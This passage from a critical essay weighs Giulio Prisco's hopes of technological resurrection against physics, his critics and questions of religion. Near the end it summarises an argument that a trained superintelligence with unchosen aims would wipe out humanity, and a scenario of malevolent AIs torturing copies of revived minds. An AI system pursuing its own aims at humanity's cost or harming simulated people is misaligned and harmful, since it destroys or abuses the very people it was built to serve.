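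Alexey Turchin and Maxim Chernyakov's *Classification of Technological Approaches to the Revival of the Dead* lists observing the Earth from a great distance as one method. Observers 101 light-years away, if there are any, would now be receiving light that left Earth 101 years ago. But a man standing in full sun reflects perhaps 150 watts of light, and at that distance only about one photon of it would reach each square metre every billion years. Catching one photon per second would require a mirror with more than fifty times the area of the Earth's surface, and the light would show only the outside of his head, not his brain.

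The traces that stayed on Earth are hard to recover for a different reason, which is that small errors in calculating the paths of molecules grow very quickly. As Scarpetta's brain decayed, the arrangement of its connections turned into heat and the motions of small molecules. In air, a molecule travels roughly 200 times its own width between collisions, so each collision multiplies an error in its calculated path by something like 200. An initial error of 10⁻³⁵ metres, about the smallest length with any meaning in present physics, would grow to the size of a molecule within a dozen collisions, or about two billionths of a second. Errors grow in the same way when the calculation runs backward, and this one would have to cover more than a century.

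Prisco acknowledges much of this in *The quest for Akashic physics and engineering*, a chapter of *Tales*, where he calls the apparent loss of information a roadblock. Chaos and heat scramble information beyond recognition, and on some interpretations of quantum theory every measurement destroys it. He answers with the many-worlds interpretation, in which all possible outcomes of a measurement occur in different branches of reality. On this view, information that seems lost in one branch still exists in the multiverse as a whole.

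Under the many-worlds interpretation, measurement does not destroy information, because the ordinary quantum equations apply without exception. But those equations also prevent people in one branch from sending messages to another, so Scarpetta's memories would be preserved where the engineers could not reach them.

If only part of the information about a person can be recovered, the rest must be filled in some other way. Tipler puts a person's memory at 10¹⁵ bits. If a terabyte of records survived, and each bit settled one bit of memory, which is a generous assumption, more than 99% of the memory would still be undetermined. Turchin and Chernyakov discuss filling such gaps at random. They hope that civilisations in parallel worlds would do the same, so that a wrong guess about a person in one world would be a correct guess about somebody in another. This is Tipler's fallback with fewer candidates,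 and the engineers would still not know whom they had revived. Turchin and Chernyakov give cryonics the best chance, followed by reconstruction from a person's data, and regard everything else as more hypothetical.

### Records kept by reality itself

All these difficulties would disappear if nature kept a readable copy of everything that happens. "Akasha" is a Sanskrit word for ether or space, and late 19th-century Western occultists used it for a cosmic memory of all events. Prisco came to think that believing in such "Akashic records" is essentially equivalent to believing in technological resurrection. Copying the dead to the future requires information about them to exist somewhere in retrievable form, and if it does, resurrecting them becomes an engineering problem.

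For a physical model, Prisco turns to the mathematician Ralph Abraham and the physicist Sisir Roy. They describe a huge network of simple connected units that lies beneath space and time and contains all times at once. Ordinary space-time, mind and matter all condense out of it. Abraham and Roy hope to use it to explain telepathy and clairvoyance as well as quantum entanglement. Prisco describes their work as a simplified toy model for preliminary study. It shows that a world with a permanent memory can be described mathematically, but gives no evidence that ours has one. The equivalence correctly identifies what resurrection needs, but it is not evidence that such a memory exists either.

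The universe might also be a computer simulation run by someone outside it. Tipler told Horgan that "of course" it is. Prisco treats it as a possibility, and in 2015 imagined people finding a way to break out. A simulation could solve the problem of recovery, because whoever runs it could save its state at regular intervals and reload Scarpetta from 1925, with no information lost to distance or heat. But they may keep no such files, and people inside would have no obvious way to ask them. Descendants of humanity who built their own simulation of 1925 would still need the missing information before they could put the right people in it.

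In *Irrational mechanics*, Prisco relies on what he calls the "cosmic operating system", Mind at Large, or God. He locates it where the ultimate laws of physics are, and says it can produce wormholes and other oddities of space-time, through either mindless natural processes or civilisations. He says it tries to keep history consistent and starts a new timeline when it has to. He also describes it as super alive and super aware. According to the Turing Church website, it has the attributes that religions have given to their gods.

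Clark liked the term but objected that a cosmic operating system need not be a person, or conscious, or intelligent, and that it might run the universe without having created it. If the term means only the laws by which the universe runs, everybody can agree that there is one, but such laws do not necessarily preserve records of people or ensure that anyone finds them. Prisco needs a living operating system to recover the dead, but the quantum weirdness he often cites supports at most one that consists only of laws.

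### To the Moon by bird

Prisco thinks most or all of his mechanisms are probably wrong, but this does not trouble him much. In *Irrational mechanics, draft Ch. 15* (Prisco, 2024), he expects better theories to replace them, followed by preliminary experiments and then even better theories.

Prisco thinks "simple, naive, wrong models" have value. In 2019 he illustrated this with a novel from the 1600s in which a man travels to the Moon by bird. The description fits Francis Godwin's *The Man in the Moone* (1638), whose hero harnesses a flock of birds. Prisco asked the audience why this wouldn't work, and someone pointed out that there is no air in space. People later reached the Moon by other means, and he thinks such stories helped by giving them the idea. He had made the same point in 2007 with Leonardo da Vinci, whose flying machines would not have flown.

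Both examples concern the means of doing something that people already had good reason to think possible. Leonardo had watched birds fly. Godwin chose a hopeless vehicle, but his readers could see that the Moon was there. Nobody has found Scarpetta's memories anywhere in the present universe, and if they no longer exist in any readable form, a better method will not recover them.

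## Is this science, religion or wishful thinking?

Even if future physics opened a way into the past, Prisco's project would still face objections. Critics have called it a religion posing as science, a hope that nothing could disprove, and a distraction from more urgent work. It also depends on the kindness of whoever exists in the far future.

### Religion in technical dress

In 2007 Prisco wrote for IEET that the mere possibility of being uploaded to the future was good enough for him "as a replacement of religion". Dale Carrico, a critic of transhumanism who taught rhetoric, thought Prisco had simply found another religion. Carrico used the term "Superlative" for thinking that stretches real technologies into unlimited ones. He said such thinking turns the attributes of God into engineering goals: omniscience becomes superintelligence, omnipotence becomes "supercapacitation" (which includes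 endless life), and perfect goodness becomes superabundance. In his account, Superlative thinkers expect to acquire the qualities that believers once contemplated in a being beyond their understanding.

Prisco argued in reply, in his essay *In Defense of Superlativity*, that nothing supernatural exists, so bodies and minds are machines that engineers could in principle copy and improve. He also assumed that he is the information encoded in his brain, because he could not see what else he might be and any other assumption seemed mystical to him.

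Carrico replied on his blog, Amor Mundi, in *Giulio Prisco's Defense of Superlative Nonsense* (2007). He is an atheist and accepted the premise, but he denied that the rest followed. He argued that a machine is something somebody devised, while science studies many things nobody devised, including organisms. Calling the body a machine therefore suggests in advance that someone could devise a better one. He added that information always exists in some material, so it may make no sense to speak of a self "migrating" from a body into a network.

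Prisco could drop the word "machine" without weakening his argument much, and say instead that the brain is a physical system whose workings another system could reproduce. The assumption about information is harder to defend. Olson thinks people are material things and still denies, without appealing to anything mystical, that a copy would be the original.

Carrico considered faith harmless when people use it for private meaning or to belong to a community, but he objected that Superlative thinkers mistake their faith for science and bring it into public decisions. He also thought that members of a movement held together by shared hopes would mistake criticism for persecution. Prisco did something like this in the comments on *Superlative Church*, an Amor Mundi post from October 2007, where he compared Carrico's attitude to homophobia. He granted that the suffering involved was not comparable,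 but said that both attitudes exclude people from politics over an unrelated personal preference. The comparison is poor because a forecast about technology is a claim about the world, which anyone may dispute.

Prisco and his colleagues answered the charge of religion with the word "unreligion". Van Nedervelde (2008), presenting the Order of Cosmic Engineers, defined it as a group that takes on the big existential questions and keeps the wholesome social and ethical features of religions while designing out the harmful ones ("none of the bad stuff, all of the good stuff"). This definition describes how an organisation behaves, so it may answer the fear of dogma and gurus, but it doesn't address Carrico's point about what the members hope for.

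Prisco soon stopped resisting the label. In a 2008 blog post quoted by the World Religions and Spirituality Project, he accepted the word "religious" if it meant seeking transcendence, truth, meaning and purpose. If he didn't find transcendence by scientific means, he wanted to build it. His 2012 article "Yes, I am a believer" stirred up "a hornets' nest of online criticism", according to dw2blog's *super technology and a possible renaissance of religion* (2012). Some of the unease came from fellow transhumanists. A writer in IEET's *Transhumanism's Dark Side* remarked that Carrico's insult "Robot Cultist" was getting close to accurate for people who, like Prisco, openly embraced cosmism as a religion. The subtitle of Prisco's 2024 book *Irrational mechanics* is "Narrative sketch of a futurist science & a new religion".

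Scholars of religion mostly agree with the later Prisco. Robert Geraci, who discusses him in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), finds an apocalyptic theology in popular books on robotics and AI. Almost all the writers reject the God of the Bible, but Geraci argues that they use biblical themes of salvation, which give their books cultural authority. Prisco fits this description only in part, since he came to welcome God as well as salvation. In *Transhumanist Religious Experience*, Horváth and Lovász argue that transhumanism is a religion as the psychologist William James understood the term. James focused on experiences that shape a person's identity, such as feelings of transcendence or access to hidden knowledge. His definition is broad enough to include many things that people don't call religion.

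These classifications do not affect whether the dead can return, since a hope that came from religion may still be achievable. They matter because they affect how far the claim may rely on the authority of science, and here Prisco has conceded much of what Carrico wanted. Prisco gives readers fair warning by subtitling his book a "narrative sketch" of "a new religion", although he also promises a science in the same subtitle.

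### Hope in place of evidence

Taylorian (2025), in *Book Review*, judges *Irrational mechanics* as a religion, which is how the book presents itself. Brandon Reece Taylorian founded Astronism, a religion centred on outer space, so he is something of a competitor. He praises the book's imagination and cosmic ambition but finds it short of revelation, ethical orientation and clear structure, which he thinks any lasting religion needs. His complaint about ethics is fair, since the book promises people the powers of gods. The lack of revelation would not trouble Prisco, who wants science to provide the reason for belief instead, but science can only do that with evidence.

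Clark pressed him on this in March 2024, in the mailing list discussion of the draft chapter on life after death. They were arguing about whether godlike "cosmic engineers" already exist. Clark thought a glance at the night sky was enough to show that they don't, because hundreds of billions of stars in this galaxy pour their energy into space and no advanced civilisation would allow such waste.

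Prisco answered that the engineers might be hiding, as naturalists hide cameras inside decoy animals. They might have harnessed only thousands or millions of stars, and he mentioned Tabby's star, which dims irregularly. They might also draw energy from the vacuum, or have left ordinary matter behind and live as "blobs of thinking quantum fields". Clark replied that dust explains Tabby's star better. Astronomers had reported in 2018 that the star dims more in blue light than in red, as it would behind fine dust. Clark also pointed out that a civilisation using astronomical amounts of energy must give off waste heat, whatever the energy's source, and that nobody has seen any. He said that perhaps humanity is the first. Prisco wrote back that he could not disagree, because Clark had said "perhaps".

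Clark persisted, arguing that by Occam's razor, people should not invent new laws of physics if the known ones explain what they observe or fail to observe. For example, he said, if physicists had found no sign of the Higgs particle at the Large Hadron Collider, they would have had to abandon the idea and explain the mass of quarks in some other way.

Prisco names no observation that would make him abandon his claims. Most of his answers to Clark made the engineers harder to detect, and undetectable engineers are compatible with anything astronomers observe. His claim about the dead is also protected from refutation, because it has no deadline and he expects a better mechanism whenever one fails. Experiments can test parts of it, such as whether a brain scan preserves memories, but a bad result would only lead him to another method.

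Clark takes "a little" hope from the conservation of information, and he plans to have his brain frozen so that as little of its information as possible gets scrambled. Prisco replied that building hope was harder for him than for Clark, because he doesn't believe that everything evolves in the reversible, deterministic way this principle requires, but that he had done it.

The principle is the best support in established physics for recovering the past, and in *Tales* Prisco relied on the many-worlds interpretation, which assumes it. By 2024 he had given up the principle but was no less hopeful, so his hope evidently never depended on it.

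Valentin Turchin distinguished hope from evidence, answering no to resurrection but leaving people free to hope. In *Knocking on Heaven's door*, Prisco responds, "For me, hope is good enough," especially hope that relies on action. He calls resurrection "not, or not only, wishful thinking, but a project".

This succeeds as a defence of hoping, since a person can reasonably hope for anything not known to be impossible. But Prisco also says he is persuaded that some form of resurrection is possible, which is a belief. In the 2007 exchange he told Carrico that he did not "believe" in anything but could be "reasonably confident" of specific outcomes. Reasonable confidence also needs reasons, and his thirty years in information technology gave him some for expecting real AI "relatively soon". Carrico called this a declaration of faith, but Prisco's forecast has held up far better than Carrico's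 doubts. Prisco had seen computers improve from year to year, though, and there has been no such visible progress in access to the past to support his confidence in resurrection.

Prisco did not expect uploading in his lifetime, he wrote in the 2007 essay, but he signed up for cryonics because "any finite probability is better than zero". That is true if the chance costs nothing, but the rule ignores price. It would also justify joining as many churches that promise an afterlife as their rules allow.

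### What the living could do first

Nobody can yet take a first step towards retrieving the dead from the past. In the years around the Russian Revolution, the anarchist poet Alexander Agienko, who called himself Svyatogor, made it a policy to postpone resurrection. He founded the Biocosmists, who kept Fedorov's aims but changed their order, putting immortality for the living first and travel between the planets second, with resurrection "relegated to third place". Svyatogor blamed Fedorov's religion for the original order. Fedorov believed in a perfect divine world beside the human one, and Svyatogor thought that people who recognise only one world should begin with those who are alive in it.

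Although Svyatogor put resurrection third, he wanted to fully reconstruct people already dead and buried. By Prisco's account, he also meant to improve them, whereas Fedorov would only have restored them. Prisco concedes that Svyatogor seems more realistic than Fedorov, because resurrection is orders of magnitude harder than immortality or space travel. (Svyatogor was less realistic about politics, as he expected the Soviet regime to adopt his philosophy, but it sent him to a labour camp.) Prisco finds the same concern about priorities in Jethro Knights, the hero of Zoltan Istvan's novel *The Transhumanist Wager*, who regards talk of raising the dead as a distraction from winning immortality now.

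Prisco's answer, in his 2007 essay on Soft Tiplerianism, is to "think big, act small". He reserves what he calls the "realistic/programmatic world" for ensuring humanity's immediate survival and taking small first steps into the cosmos, and keeps resurrection out of it. In practice, his order of work is close to Svyatogor's, and his arrangements with a cryonics company suggest that he isn't content to wait for rescue.

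Carrico also thought that a distant vision distorts judgement in the present even if nobody works on it. He borrowed the computer scientist Jaron Lanier's example of word processors that "correct" things that were not mistakes. In his view, programmers put up with this feature because they were already picturing a machine with real judgement. He also cited disputes over whether public money for nanotechnology should follow present research or grander visions of the field. Prisco replied that the timescales were too different for one to affect the other, and that he hated the word processor feature and always switched it off.

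Prisco's own habits don't show that a whole movement has the right priorities. But Carrico's examples come from fields in which the vision was close enough to reality to attract programmers and funding. Copying the dead to the future attracts neither, so at present it can take up only people's reading time.

Prisco also claims that the vision does practical good. In 2007 he wanted transhumanists to adopt the idea because he thought it would reach people outside their own circles, give them hope and move them to "roll up their sleeves". His historical example is the Soviet space programme, which George Carey argues was informed and energised by cosmism in his BBC film *Knocking on Heaven's Door*, the source of Prisco's chapter title. Fedorov mentored Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the pioneer of astronautics, and Prisco says that Tsiolkovsky's drive came from his philosophy. That is plausible for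 Tsiolkovsky, but less so for the programme as a whole, which flew its first satellites and cosmonauts on versions of a missile designed to carry nuclear warheads. The vision could also discourage effort, because people who are sure that everyone will return, and that the wait will feel like nothing, have less reason to hurry about curing diseases or preserving brains.

### Who would wake the dead, and why

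In 2007 Prisco was "not at all certain" that his descendants would be willing to revive him, but in his later work he mostly assumes good will. The Turing Church website, as quoted by the World Religions and Spirituality Project, says that God raises love and compassion to the status of "fundamental forces" that drive the evolution of the universe. Prisco offers no way to measure these two, though physicists can measure the other fundamental forces.

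In *Little green Gods*, another chapter of *Tales*, Prisco considers whether "benevolent alien providers of resurrection services", rather than human descendants, might revive the dead. The idea came from his friend Dan Massey, who died in 2013. Massey thought that much older civilisations must have mastered resurrection long ago, which would make people on Earth "the clients, not the service company". Prisco does not rule this out, but he says that betting on our own descendants seems safer. He also finds it more useful, because it motivates people to help bring about a godlike human civilisation. That is a reason to spread the idea, but it doesn't make our descendants more likely to choose to resurrect the dead.

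In the same chapter, Prisco disagrees with Richard Dawkins, who accepts that superhuman aliens probably exist but would not call them gods, because they would have evolved from simpler beginnings. Prisco thinks their origins don't matter, and he will call something a god if it looks, acts and thunders like one. But a being could meet that standard through power alone, without having kind motives. Dawkins gives a warning in the passage Prisco quotes, comparing such aliens to missionaries whom Stone Age peoples took for gods, and who exploited the honour "to the hilt".

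Prisco trusts post-humans mainly because he sees them as our kin. He expects "mind children", the roboticist Hans Moravec's term for humanity's artificial descendants, to settle the stars. He argues that humanity will keep its basic identity as it develops, as children do when they grow up. In his view, people will add artificial intelligence to themselves and engineers will build AIs around "mind grafts" from uploaded humans, until nobody can tell humans and AIs apart. He therefore sees no need to fear a takeover, "because the post-humans will be ourselves".

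This is reassuring about descendants who start out as people, but it applies much less to AIs that contain no human graft, which engineers already build. Human emulation may be a century away, and until it arrives, the most capable artificial minds will be children only in the sense that people made them.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that such minds would kill everyone. They say that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece, and so cannot choose what aims the systems end up with. They expect a superintelligence to pursue strange aims of its own and wipe out humanity as a side effect. Prisco reviewed the book for the online magazine Mindplex in 2025 and rejected its warning of extinction. Many AI researchers also think the warning is too confident. But picturing AIs as mind children cannot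 refute it, because that assumes they will inherit human values, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to start Prisco's chain of love, which begins with a person who misses a parent, and his hope of resurrection would depend on Massey's aliens.

Future minds might also be harmless but uninterested in reviving the dead, as Valentin Turchin expected. He saw no need for resurrection in the evolution of the cosmos, and wrote that people, like the apes they came from, "are not worth resurrection". His comparison is less discouraging than he intended, since biologists are now trying to bring back something like the mammoth without being attached to any individual mammoth. Curiosity might be enough reason for future minds to revive the dead, but it would not ensure that the dead woke up in a pleasant simulation of home instead of a laboratory.

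Cruelty would be worse than either. Anyone who could run a copy of a mind could run it a thousand times, under any conditions, and the dead could not refuse. Alexey Turchin, who wrote the classification of revival methods with Chernyakov and is a different person from Valentin, has considered malevolent AIs that torture people and proposed a remedy. Benevolent AIs would create many copies of a victim's next moment, each without the pain. If a perfect copy is the same person, the victim should then expect to find himself in one of the painless copies. The benevolent AIs would have to outnumber the cruel ones enormously, whereas Prisco more or less takes good will for granted.

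Both the remedy and the danger depend on the view of identity that Prisco needs. If Olson is right, a hostile AI that tried to revive and torture Scarpetta would instead be torturing a new man with Scarpetta's memories, which would be terrible for the new man but would not harm Scarpetta. If Prisco is right, the same means that would let him see his mother again could also be used to harm the dead.
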